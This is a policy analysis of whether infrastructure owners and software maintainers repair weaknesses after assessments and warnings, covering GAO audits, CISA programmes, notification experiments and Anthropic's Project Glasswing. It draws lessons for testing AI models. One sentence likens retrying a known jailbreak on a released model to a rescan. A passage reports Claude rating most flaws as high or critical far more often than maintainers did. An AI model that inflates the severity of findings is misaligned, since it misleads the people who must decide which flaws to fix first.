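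DHS objected that asking too much might damage the relationships its advisors had built, which officials told GAO mattered more than additional information. They gave a similar reason for not promoting the surveys too forcefully. The worry is reasonable, since an owner who feels interrogated can stop cooperating, and DHS then loses both the assessment and the data. But there was little evidence for it in 2012. No owner was known to have refused the existing follow-up, and DHS had missed most of the follow-ups it was supposed to do. GAO replied that knowing why owners hold back would help DHS improve the service, which might bring in owners who had stayed away.

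Any programme that depends on consent has this problem, including government institutes' testing of AI models. Testers need the developer's goodwill to get access again, which makes it awkward to ask whether the developer fixed the flaws they found and, if not, why not. One solution is for both sides to agree to these questions as a condition of the first visit, so that testers don't have to decide each time whether to risk asking.

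### What changed after the audit

DHS agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, but GAO judged at the time that DHS's plans did not fully address two of them and might not address another two. According to GAO's web page for the audit, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, DHS had started by September 2013 to give each site a unique number in both databases, which solved the problem with street names. By November 2014 it had automated scripts to check the data. DHS also built a system in 2013 for recording refusals and later updated its follow-up questions.

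The most useful change was probably in how DHS delivered the dashboard. Currie (2016), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, his testimony to Congress for GAO, reported that DHS moved to a web-based system in February 2013, so owners no longer had to wait for an advisor to bring the dashboard. DHS said that overdue deliveries had dropped significantly, but the testimony gives no new figure to compare with the 60 per cent of 2011, so DHS's statement is the only evidence it offers for the size of the improvement.

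Repeated federal requests had also become a more visible reason for owners to decline assessments. Between October 2010 and September 2013, different parts of DHS carried out more than 5,300 assessments with six voluntary tools. Over the same period, rules on port and chemical security required as many as 7,600 owners to assess themselves. Field staff described "federal fatigue" among owners whom several agencies had approached. An official at an association of infrastructure owners said the requests went beyond what was needed to produce useful information.

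As in 2012, GAO could not determine whether different DHS offices had visited the same sites, because the offices recorded names and addresses differently. The tools were also hard to compare. One for rail bridges had 17 questions, one for transit systems had 205, and the 2012 survey still had 1,500 variables. DHS therefore could not tell whether it was wearing out the goodwill of some owners while missing others altogether.

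Some chemical plants could be missed by both voluntary and compulsory programmes. After rules for high-risk chemical facilities took effect in 2007, the DHS office that enforced them asked the advisors to stop offering voluntary assessments at the plants it regulated, to avoid confusion and overlap. The advisors then cut back their work in the sector. But plants move in and out of regulation as their operations change, and a former official of the enforcing office warned that, without constant coordination, some might get no visits from either programme. As of March 2016, DHS had a working group on these problems but no results to report.

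### Pipelines and water utilities

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, oversees the security of American pipelines. Until it began issuing binding directives in 2021, it relied on guidelines and on reviews whose recommendations operators could ignore. Some reviews looked at a company's overall security planning, and others at individual facilities. A typical recommendation might be to hold an annual security drill.

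GAO's 2010 audit of this programme found that TSA had mostly not put its recommendations to operators in writing and had not followed up on them. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that, for more than five years, TSA had not tracked the recommendations from its company reviews. TSA had started keeping records after the first audit, but one of its databases covered only reviews from November 2010 to February 2013, and many of its fields were blank or wrong.

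TSA officials blamed staff limits for the small number of reviews. A lack of staff may also explain why nobody resumed the tracking for so long, but it probably doesn't explain why the tracking stopped. The database ends in the middle of fiscal year 2013, when TSA's pipeline branch was at its largest, with 14 full-time staff. The branch had the same number in fiscal year 2012 and one in 2014.

TSA also had trouble deciding which facilities to review. Its guidelines asked operators to identify their own critical facilities, and the operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified none. GAO thought unclear definitions in the guidelines might be partly responsible. An operator also has an incentive to read an unclear definition narrowly, since a facility it does not identify as critical is unlikely to be reviewed. TSA's tool for ranking pipelines by risk was last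 updated in 2014, used 2010 figures for how much each system carried, and treated the threat to every pipeline as equal.

TSA's response to GAO's ten recommendations is also a small test of voluntary findings, because GAO cannot compel a federal agency to follow its recommendations. GAO publishes the status of each one and closes it only when satisfied with the documents the agency provides. By the end of 2020 TSA had satisfied GAO on seven, including a new system, in place by April 2020, for recording recommendations to operators and monitoring their status. An eighth followed in 2021 and the last two in December 2023, so all ten are now closed as implemented.

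That is a far better record than the one in six from DHS's survey, and persistent public follow-up probably helped. The result doesn't fully carry over to private companies such as pipeline operators, because they don't answer to Congress, which funds TSA and reads GAO's reports. TSA also finished the easier items first, as the theory would predict. New procedures and clearer definitions took two years or less, while an outside review of the risk-ranking tool took five.

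GAO can also close a recommendation before the underlying problem is solved. It had asked TSA for a workforce plan, and closed the recommendation because TSA produced one. That assessment, delivered in May 2021, found that TSA needed 41 per cent more staff for its pipeline mission and lacked people with cybersecurity qualifications.

Results were more encouraging among water utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency, which leads federal work on water sector security, arranged voluntary cybersecurity assessments for utilities and followed up on them. Its follow-up found that 146 of 264 utilities, or 55 per cent, had adopted the cybersecurity framework that the assessments promoted. This is more than three times the share of owners who credited DHS's survey with a finished improvement, but the two figures measure different things. Adopting a framework means organising security work in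 a recommended way, which a utility can do before it has fixed any particular weakness. Utilities that volunteer for an assessment may also already be inclined to adopt the framework.

### What later figures measure

DHS has since published higher figures for its infrastructure services. According to its *FY 2020-2022 Annual Performance Report* (2021), the share of facilities "likely to integrate" what they learned from an assessment or survey into security improvements was 90 per cent in fiscal year 2016, then 92, 87, 88 and 86 per cent over the next four years. DHS beat its target every year, even after raising it from 80 to 85 per cent in 2019.

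These figures measure intention. An owner who has just had a free and helpful visit has no reason to say it will ignore the advice, and the figures would not change if its budget committee rejected every proposal a month later. They can't be compared directly with the 21 per cent of owners who had completed improvements in 2011, because the service and the questions had changed. But if both measures are roughly right for their time, a large majority of owners intend to act and far fewer have finished anything about six months later. Intention is therefore a poor target, since DHS could meet it without any owner making improvements.

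In the same report, DHS does count repairs by federal agencies, giving the share of serious weaknesses on their networks that they fixed within a deadline. DHS can scan those networks itself and order the agencies to act. Private owners can refuse both scans and orders, and for them DHS reports what they say they are likely to do.

According to MeriTalk's account of DHS's budget request for fiscal year 2020, 85 per cent of infrastructure operators had carried out at least one recommendation after a CISA cybersecurity assessment. That is five times the 17 per cent of 2011. Part of the difference may be real, because the CISA assessments gave recommendations, which the old survey did not, and changing computer settings can be much quicker than building a fence.

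However, the percentage counts any operator that carried out at least one recommendation, so it doesn't measure how many recommendations were carried out. If 100 operators each received ten recommendations and 85 of them carried out only the easiest, the programme could truthfully report 85 per cent while 915 of the 1,000 recommendations remained undone. The figure would be the same if those 85 operators had carried out all ten. The operators were also reporting on themselves, and the percentage was published without the number who had answered. It is good evidence that most operators who take a cybersecurity assessment do something with it, but almost no evidence of how much they do.

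In late 2019, CISA used a Federal Register notice to ask industry whether one of its voluntary assessment programmes was effective and how to improve it, according to Nextgov's *CISA Wants Feedback on Its Vulnerability Assessments* (2019). The programme was about a year old, was open to all 16 infrastructure sectors and cost the government roughly $2.2 million a year. It let operators compare their cyber defences with one another's and find specific weaknesses. A public request for comments mostly reaches people who read the Federal Register, and owners who took an assessment and forgot about it are unlikely to respond.

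### CISA's capacity today

DHS's capacity for site visits appears to have grown little in the years after the audit. It had 88 positions for protective security advisors in July 2011 and 89 advisors in the field in July 2016. From 2009 to 2011, DHS carried out about 950 surveys and assessments a year, or roughly one a month for each advisor. Advisors also had to recruit owners, deliver results, follow up and work with state and local officials.

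CISA still lists the Infrastructure Survey Tool, which GAO audited, among its voluntary assessments, alongside newer services such as the Security Assessment at First Entry. The newer assessment uses standard language and high-level descriptions of weaknesses, and CISA designed it to produce a report in under two hours. That would remove the delay that left owners waiting for months in 2011. However, the standard wording makes the report less detailed. An owner can learn from it that the entrance needs better control, but is less likely to learn how to rebuild a particular gate. For an owner who knew little about security beforehand, a short report delivered immediately is probably more useful than a thorough one delivered months later.

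Funding may limit how many owners get either kind of assessment. In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut CISA's 2026 budget by $491 million, saying it wanted the agency to return to its core mission, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration proposes $491M cut to CISA in 2026 budget plan* (2025). The size of the proposed cut alone is weak evidence of how assessments would fare, because they make up a small part of CISA's spending. The cybersecurity programme of 2019 cost less than half of one per cent of that amount.

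Assessments depend on staff, however, and follow-up depends on staff having time left over. An agency short of advisors would probably keep offering visits, which owners request and the agency can count, and miss the six-month follow-up calls. DHS missed three in five of those calls in 2011, when it had 88 advisor positions and did not expect a cut of this size.

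## What rescans and controlled experiments show after owners are warned

Most of DHS's figures on voluntary programmes rest on what owners said they had done or meant to do. Outsiders can check whether some weaknesses have been fixed without asking the owner. A device connected directly to the internet responds to messages from anyone, and its response often reveals what software it runs and whether that software has a known flaw. Researchers or officials send messages to a very large number of internet addresses and list the devices whose responses show a flaw. They identify and warn the owners, then scan again some weeks later. If a device no longer gives a response that shows the flaw, they count it as fixed.

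A rescan checks the device directly instead of relying on the owner's word, but the result can be wrong. A vulnerable device may appear fixed because it has moved to a new address or because the owner has blocked only the scanner. A patched device may still be listed as vulnerable if the scanner relies on version numbers, because some suppliers patch a flaw without changing the number that the device reports.

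A rescan also covers only what is visible from outside. In 2025, a CISA team working inside an infrastructure operator's network found shared passwords and an open path to the control systems, neither of which an internet scan would have shown. Retrying a known jailbreak on a released AI model, which anyone with an account can do, is roughly equivalent to a rescan. If the jailbreak fails, the developer has probably blocked that input, but a slightly different one may still work.

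### CISA's ransomware warnings

The largest American programme of this kind, the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, began in January 2023 under a 2022 law. The law required CISA to find systems with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use and to warn their owners. CISA first warned 93 organisations whose Microsoft Exchange email servers had a flaw known as ProxyNotShell.

CISA's regional staff phone or email the owner. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, the warning gives the device's make, model and internet address, how CISA detected the problem and how to fix it. The owner is not required to act on it.

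CISA can warn subscribers to its free scanning service sooner than other owners because it already knows whom to contact. It finds other vulnerable devices through public and commercial data, and can use its subpoena power to help identify who runs them.

CISA sent 1,754 of these warnings in 2023 and kept scanning afterwards. *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* reports that in 852 cases, or 49 per cent, the owner had patched the device, protected it with a compensating control or taken it offline. This is better evidence than the 2012 audit provides, because CISA checked for itself and counted devices rather than owners who had taken at least one action. The other 902 devices still appeared to have a flaw that criminals were known to exploit, even though CISA had warned their owners.

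The warnings went mostly to public bodies and hospitals, so the 49 per cent is only weak evidence about power plants and pipelines. Government facilities, a category that includes schools and universities, received 641 warnings and health care received 440, together 62 per cent of the total. Energy companies received 173, chemical companies 15 and water utilities 10. The government category also includes federal agencies, whose repairs were not all voluntary because they have to meet binding deadlines for some flaws. CISA doesn't say how many federal agencies there were.

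CISA also says that organisations using its scanning service typically cut their "risk and exposure" by 40 per cent within 12 months, and that most improve within 90 days. More than 7,600 organisations had enrolled when it published the figure. CISA does not explain how it calculates exposure.

Like CISA's earlier figures on encryption repairs, neither percentage has a comparison group, so neither shows what owners would have done without CISA. The timing of enrolment may also inflate the 40 per cent. If organisations tend to enrol when their systems are in an unusually bad state, some of the improvement would have happened without the scans.

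CISA could measure the effect of its warnings with little extra work. Its staff can't phone 1,754 owners on the same day, so some have to wait. If CISA contacted owners in random order within each level of urgency, those still waiting would form a comparison group, and no owner would have to go without a warning for the experiment.

### Experiments with a comparison group

In 2014, university researchers tested the effect of warning operators about Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts connections for many popular web servers. The flaw let attackers read a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. About three weeks after it became public, the researchers randomly divided the operators of some 150,000 devices that were still vulnerable into two groups and emailed one group before the other. Before the second group received its warning, operators in the first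 group had patched 39.5 per cent of their devices, compared with 26.8 per cent in the second.

The researchers described this as an increase in patching of nearly 50 per cent, since 39.5 per cent is 47 per cent more than 26.8 per cent. Operators who got the email patched 395 of every 1,000 devices, and would have patched about 268 without it. The warning therefore caused about 127 additional repairs per 1,000 devices, and 605 devices remained vulnerable. An agency that rescanned without a comparison group would have credited its warnings with all 395 repairs, about three times the real effect.

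Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) then tested what kind of warning works best. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, they notified thousands of organisations about three kinds of problem. Some had industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, so this experiment is the closest to critical infrastructure. Others had services that a firewall blocked under the old internet addressing system but that were open under the newer one, or had machines that attackers could use to flood a third party with traffic.

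The researchers varied the recipient, the amount of detail, whether the message linked to a website, and whether they translated it. Writing directly to the contact in the public registration records, with the details in the message itself, worked best. Going through a national response team, which handles computer emergencies for a country, was less effective. With the best method, 11 per cent more of the contacts dealt with the problem than in the comparison group.

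Most contacts still did nothing, and many of those who acted fixed only some of their affected machines. Reminders did not help. If owners had overlooked the first message, a second should have prompted some to act, so the result suggests that many had never received a message or had decided not to make the fixes.

In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) tried to reach the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites through standard addresses such as "webmaster", registered contacts, hosting companies and trusted intermediaries. They sent 35,832 reports, but recipients opened only 2,064 of them, or 5.8 per cent. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40 per cent.

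The campaign can have led to at most about 830 repairs (40 per cent of 2,064), or 2.3 per cent of the reports sent, and some of those owners would have made the repair anyway. After a month, 74.5 per cent of the websites were still exploitable. Most of the others had stopped being exploitable for reasons unconnected with any report that an owner had read. The warnings had a statistically significant but marginal effect.

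In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, the same group, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, tried again with more than 24,000 domains. They also tried phone calls and social media, but neither looked more promising than email. Spam filters stopped some messages, and some recipients did not trust the messages they received. Other owners knew about the problem but hesitated to fix it. Phone calls may work better for CISA, whose staff can give owners a number to call to verify their identity.

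Finding the right person to warn has not become easier. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes growing numbers of vulnerable systems and affected parties, which leave researchers looking for a scalable way to find reliable contact details. *Make notifications great again*, a study of badly configured nameservers (the machines that translate web names into numerical addresses), notes that even a message that reaches its recipient may be distrusted, overlooked, ignored or misunderstood, and that these failures become more common as the volume of messages grows.

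### Warnings that worked

Two later experiments had much higher repair rates. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with an internet provider to study 1,688 of its household customers whose equipment attackers could use to amplify attacks on others. The provider emailed some customers and quarantined others, replacing their normal connection with a page that explained the problem, although they could release themselves. It took no action with the rest.

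Of the quarantined customers, 87 per cent fixed the problem, compared with 76 per cent of those who were only emailed. Over half of the customers the provider never contacted also stopped being vulnerable. Many had been running the vulnerable service only temporarily, so it disappeared from the scan without being fixed. CISA's count has the same weakness, because a device unplugged for unrelated reasons looks the same as one taken offline after a warning.

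In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) scanned 1.3 million websites and found that 12.7 per cent had a setting that broke data protection rules and exposed the owner to legal liability. They ran a randomised experiment on 4,754 of these sites, varying the warning's sender, its medium and the reason it gave for making the change. Across all the warned groups, 56.6 per cent of owners fixed the setting, compared with 9.2 per cent in the comparison group.

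The way the researchers presented the warning made a large difference. An email from computer scientists about a privacy problem led 33.9 per cent of owners to make the change, while a paper letter from a legal research group about compliance led 76.3 per cent to do so. Paper gets past spam filters, and a letter about the law shows owners that the problem could cost them money, which raises A, the owner's own loss in the economic argument. The repair was also cheap, because owners only had to change a setting rather than replace a controller.

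| Experiment | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one | Repairs caused per 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 39.5% | 26.8% | 127 |
| Çetin and colleagues, email only | 76% | over 50% | under 260 |
| Çetin and colleagues, quarantine | 87% | over 50% | under 370 |
| Maass and colleagues, all warnings | 56.6% | 9.2% | 474 |

The experiments covered different weaknesses over different periods, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. But the column for owners who got no warning shows why CISA's 49 per cent is hard to interpret. If the owners CISA warned would have acted on their own as often as the Heartbleed operators did, they would have fixed about 470 of the 1,754 devices anyway, and the warnings caused about 380 repairs. If they were like the website owners, the warnings caused about 690 repairs, and if they were like the internet provider's customers, possibly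 none. CISA's data can't settle this, but the warnings probably caused a substantial number of repairs, because the flaws were serious and the owners may not have known about them.

The results broadly fit the prediction that warnings help owners who did not know about a weakness but do little for those who had decided against paying to fix it. They also show that repair rates can vary greatly even when the warnings are equally accurate.

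The main obstacle in several of these experiments was reaching the owner, which is mostly not a problem when the owner has asked for the assessment. UK AISI and CAISI know whom to contact at each developer, so the repair rate of about 40 per cent that Stock and colleagues found among owners who read the report is more relevant to them than the 5.8 per cent who opened it. Even 40 per cent may be too high for a typical owner, since people who open a security report from a stranger presumably care more about security than most.

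### When maintainers cannot keep up

An owner who has read the report and wants to act may still lack the time. AI has made this much worse, because it finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project gives selected companies and open-source developers access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the following counts for 2 November.

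| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, so the table's rows are not successive stages of a single process. Still, the table shows that delivering reports is no longer the main problem, since maintainers had acknowledged 71 per cent of them but released patches for 12 per cent.

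Much of the delay comes before any report is sent. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they don't yet have the capacity to report. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through them. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or not worth fixing, but the rest still need to be reported.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a less favourable count. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list that withholds details until they are safe to publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed, so the repair rate was 4 per cent.

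Both the 217 and the 629 come from Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, but only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, to give users time to install the patch. The 629 is therefore the better measure of repairs. Garrity emphasised that only 15 more findings were marked as fixed between 8 September and 2 November, but the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from the 421 he had cited in September to 629.

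Even 12 per cent understates how often maintainers eventually fix reported weaknesses, because many of the reports were new. If owners fix half of the weaknesses reported to them but need six months to do so, and an assessor sent 1,000 reports six months ago and another 1,000 yesterday, owners will have fixed 500 of the 2,000. That is 25 per cent, although they will eventually fix 50 per cent. The faster the assessor sends new reports, the lower the percentage fixed so far, even if owners work just as hard.

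In September, the ledger of Anthropic's reports had about 2,300 findings that maintainers had received or fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By 2 November it had 5,083. More than half of the reports were therefore about eight weeks old or less, which is shorter than the 90 days Anthropic usually waits before publication.

But new reports don't explain all of the gap. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). By November those reports were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by May, which is very unlikely, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of those flaws. The share could be higher only if many of the May reports were duplicates, which Anthropic stopped counting in its November update.

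A fairer measure would be the share of all flaws reported in a given month that maintainers had patched 90 days later. Comparing this share from month to month would show whether maintainers were falling behind.

Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on Garrity's analysis before the article was published. It had already explained the low number of patches in May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying that most reports were still early in the 90-day period and that some maintainers patched flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that the low number reflected a real problem, because its findings were adding to the work of people who were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

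In the same post, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, and in May the slower ones were still unpatched. It therefore makes maintainers look faster than they are, which is the opposite of the repair rate's bias.

### Which reports deserve a repair

Some of the unfixed findings did not need fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Stenberg has also credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that curl fixed in October, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026). Since 26 October the curl project has accepted reports of low and medium severity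 only as public issues, because there were so many.

On the dashboard, outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they checked, which seems to conflict with curl's experience. But they had checked only about a sixth of all the findings, and their figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Many reports now reach maintainers without this check. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends findings straight to projects that ask for them, and nobody has to publish an unchecked finding after 90 days.

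The quality of reports also varies between projects. In a sample of 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the reports his team received were as good as people's, and sometimes better.

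The models also overrate the severity of flaws. In Garrity's September count of flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude classed 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3 per cent. A maintainer with limited time needs to know which flaws to fix first, and a list that marks nearly all of them urgent does not help. Infrastructure assessors must also decide which flaws to put first, and a shorter report with a believable order of priority might lead to more repairs than a complete one.

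KIberblick's own, much smaller project weakly supports this. It reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects after checking each one and preparing evidence that the maintainers could verify. It says 80 per cent have been fixed. KIberblick has an interest in the result, as does VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Small batches of reports are also easier to handle, whatever their quality.

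### Departments that searched their own code

A British exercise in 2026 involved the people who would have to make the repairs from the start. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department, brought together teams from nine government organisations for weekly sessions over a month. With help from UK AISI, the teams used the latest AI models to search code that government bodies had published.

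The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. In one case, an outsider could have run their own code inside the automated system behind an important digital service by posting a specially structured comment. The model usage fees were £13,000, or about £32 per finding, and staff time would add a good deal to that.

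The departments had advantages that open-source volunteers lack. They were paid to look after the code, had their own procedures for fixing it, and sorted the findings before passing them on. One team ran each piece of code through six AI steps that checked one another's conclusions, and a person then reviewed every line of what remained. In one case the AI lowered a finding's rating after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place.

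The centre doesn't say how many of the 407 findings were critical, or how many of the less serious ones the departments fixed. It had no comparison group, and some of the findings were already known and covered by compensating controls. The departments reported their own repairs, although anyone could in principle check them because the code is public. The centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", and plans a second phase with more departments and non-public code.

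Software companies that look for flaws in their own products also seem to fix them quickly. Anthropic reported in its May update that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers had used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributed largely to their fixing their own code. None of these fixes appear in the ledger, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws Glasswing has removed overall. AI developers are more like Mozilla than like volunteer maintainers because they have paid engineers and control their own products, so a staff shortage is a less convincing excuse for leaving a finding unfixed.

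### The American clearinghouse

To ease the load on people who fix software, President Trump's June 2026 order gave the US Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

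The White House announced the initiative, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, and companies and suppliers of open-source software take part voluntarily. At the launch, the administration said it was already receiving information about flaws and prioritising patches (CyberScoop, 2026). Two weeks later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still listed important questions about the initiative as open.

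A clearinghouse could prevent some of the wasted effort that shows up in Anthropic's numbers. By November, Anthropic's ledger had 1,654 duplicates, and some of the flaws in it had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Central checking would also spare maintainers some false alarms. But a clearinghouse does not write patches, and it can become another queue. Li and colleagues found that contacting owners directly worked better than going through a national response team, so Gold Eagle would probably do best to sort and confirm the findings and let the finder contact the maintainer.

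Gold Eagle receives and prioritises reports, but that activity, like CAISI's count of completed evaluations, does not show that flaws get fixed. To show that, Gold Eagle would have to publish how many of the flaws it passed on were patched within a fixed time, and the same figure for flaws that reached maintainers without its help.

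## What happens when fixing is compulsory

A hospital can ignore a CISA warning about a vulnerable server, but a federal civilian agency has a legal duty to act. In 2014 Congress gave DHS the power to issue binding operational directives, which tell these agencies what to fix and usually by when. CISA writes the directives and tracks how 99 agencies comply. The directives do not cover national security systems or some systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence services run.

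CISA starts by choosing a problem, and is supposed to consult other agencies while it drafts the order. After issuing the order, it tracks progress through its own scans or the agencies' reports. For weaknesses on internet-facing systems, it scans the agencies' networks and sends each agency a weekly list of what it found and how to fix it. An agency that can't meet the deadline must usually send CISA a plan explaining what is delaying it and when it will finish.

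Agencies face little punishment for failing to follow the orders. In 2021, CISA told them to report their progress on a list of dangerous flaws but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Pressure comes instead from Congress and from the White House budget office, which receives DHS's progress reports and influences agencies' funding. The federal record therefore shows what a legal duty and regular checking can achieve without fines.

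### Four years of a 30-day deadline

The first directive, in May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical weakness that DHS's scans found on their internet-facing systems. Agencies had no deadline before that. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives the results by year, with each year starting on 21 May.

| Year | Fixed within 30 days | Median time to fix | Average time to fix |
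|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of some 3,600 critical weaknesses on time, or 69 per cent. This is strong evidence of how many they fixed on time, because DHS rescanned the systems instead of asking the agencies. It is weaker evidence of why they did so, because GAO gives no figures for the years before the directive. The table shows agencies getting better at meeting a deadline, but some of the improvement may have come from better tools or easier weaknesses.

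DHS blamed the fall in the last year on a 35-day government shutdown that sent home many of the people who make repairs. The shutdown can't easily explain the whole fall. It could have disrupted the 30-day period only for weaknesses that DHS found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, which together make up 65 days, or 18 per cent of the year. Even if agencies had missed the deadline for all of those weaknesses and fixed 85 per cent of the others on time, the rate for the year would have been about 70 per cent, but it was 61 per cent. Unless DHS found an unusual number of weaknesses in those 65 days, something else also lowered the rate.

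In April 2019 CISA replaced the order with a stricter one. Agencies now had 15 days to fix critical weaknesses and 30 days to fix those rated high, the next category down.

### Weaknesses that a patch won't fix

A patch or a changed setting can fix most weaknesses that a scan finds. A May 2018 directive dealt with harder problems in "high value assets", the government's term for the systems that matter most to an agency or the country. Agencies had listed 851 of these systems by October 2019.

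DHS was to examine the 212 most critical systems itself. Each needed two assessments every three years, one in which testers probe the system and one in which they review its design, so DHS had to carry out at least 142 assessments a year. It completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019, and the programme's manager said DHS did not have the resources for more. Outside firms and the agencies were to examine the other 639 systems, but they could not start because DHS had not issued the guidance.

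DHS found 196 major or critical weaknesses in the 134 assessments it completed. It ordered agencies to fix them within 30 days, but they fixed only 36, or 18 per cent, in that time. They had fixed another 85 by early October 2019, and 75 were still open. DHS's own performance measure put the share fixed within 30 days at about 30 per cent. That was also below its target, which was only 45 per cent even though DHS had ordered agencies to meet the 30-day deadline.

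Late assessments and late repairs together reduce the share of weaknesses that get fixed, as they do in a voluntary programme. DHS completed 47 per cent of the required assessments over the two years, and agencies had fixed 62 per cent of the serious weaknesses they found. If the missing assessments would have found weaknesses at the same rate, agencies had fixed about 29 per cent of the serious weaknesses that a full programme would have uncovered. The share may be higher if DHS examined the worst systems first.

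Agencies were slow largely because the repairs were big. DHS explained that repairs such as dividing up a badly arranged network take planning, purchasing and testing, and one agency expected to need more than a year to redesign its network. Another agency did not fix a weakness within 30 days or send DHS the required monthly reports. The pattern fits the economic prediction that owners make cheap repairs first, and it suggests that a deadline alone does not speed up expensive repairs much.

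GAO criticised DHS's measure because it counted only completed repairs, although the directive let an agency submit a plan when 30 days was not enough. It recommended bringing the measure into line with the directive. That would be fairer to agencies, but the measure would then track compliance, and an agency could comply for years without fixing the weakness. DHS could avoid this problem by publishing figures for both compliance and completed repairs.

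A 2022 law on cybersecurity at the Department of Veterans Affairs also required GAO to evaluate an independent assessment of the department and the department's plan for acting on the results. GAO found that, as of July 2025, the department had still not implemented recommendations, including one to ensure that mitigating controls were in place.

### Orders that CISA could not check

In September 2016 DHS gave agencies 45 days to deal with urgent weaknesses in firewalls and other network devices. Six months later they had fixed about half of the affected devices, and they did not report finishing until October 2018, almost two years after the deadline. Many of the devices needed replacing, and some supported work that agencies could not easily interrupt.

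CISA reported that agencies had secured more than 11,000 devices. However, CISA relied on the agencies' own reports, because its scanners could not detect devices inside their networks. GAO looked more closely at 12 agencies. Five had finished on time and five had finished late, but two could not show that they had done everything the order required. DHS had nevertheless reported that all the agencies had completed it.

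CISA had independently checked the repairs for only two of the five directives that GAO examined. It said it lacked the automated tools and staff to check the others. GAO accepted that CISA could not verify every report and suggested checking a selection based on risk. Even a few unannounced checks would give an agency reason to be careful about reporting a repair as complete.

AI testers would run into the same limit, because they can't see from outside whether a developer has tightened access to a model's weights.

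The order agencies obeyed most readily was also one of the easiest. In September 2017 DHS told them to find products made by the Russian security company Kaspersky and start removing them within 90 days. Ten of GAO's 12 agencies reported having none, and the other two removed theirs by early December. By April 2018 every agency covered had said it was free of the products, though here too CISA relied on their reports.

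CISA could check compliance with an October 2017 order on email and website security by scanning, but the results depend heavily on what one counts. In May 2019, agencies had met each requirement on between 83 and 99 per cent of their internet domains, but only six of 83 agencies, or 7 per cent, had met every requirement on every domain. Reporting either result alone would misrepresent agencies' progress.

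Six agencies were fully compliant in October 2018. By the following May, three of them had fallen out of full compliance and three others had reached it, leaving the total at six. Agencies keep adding new systems, so a repair that passes inspection once may need checking again.

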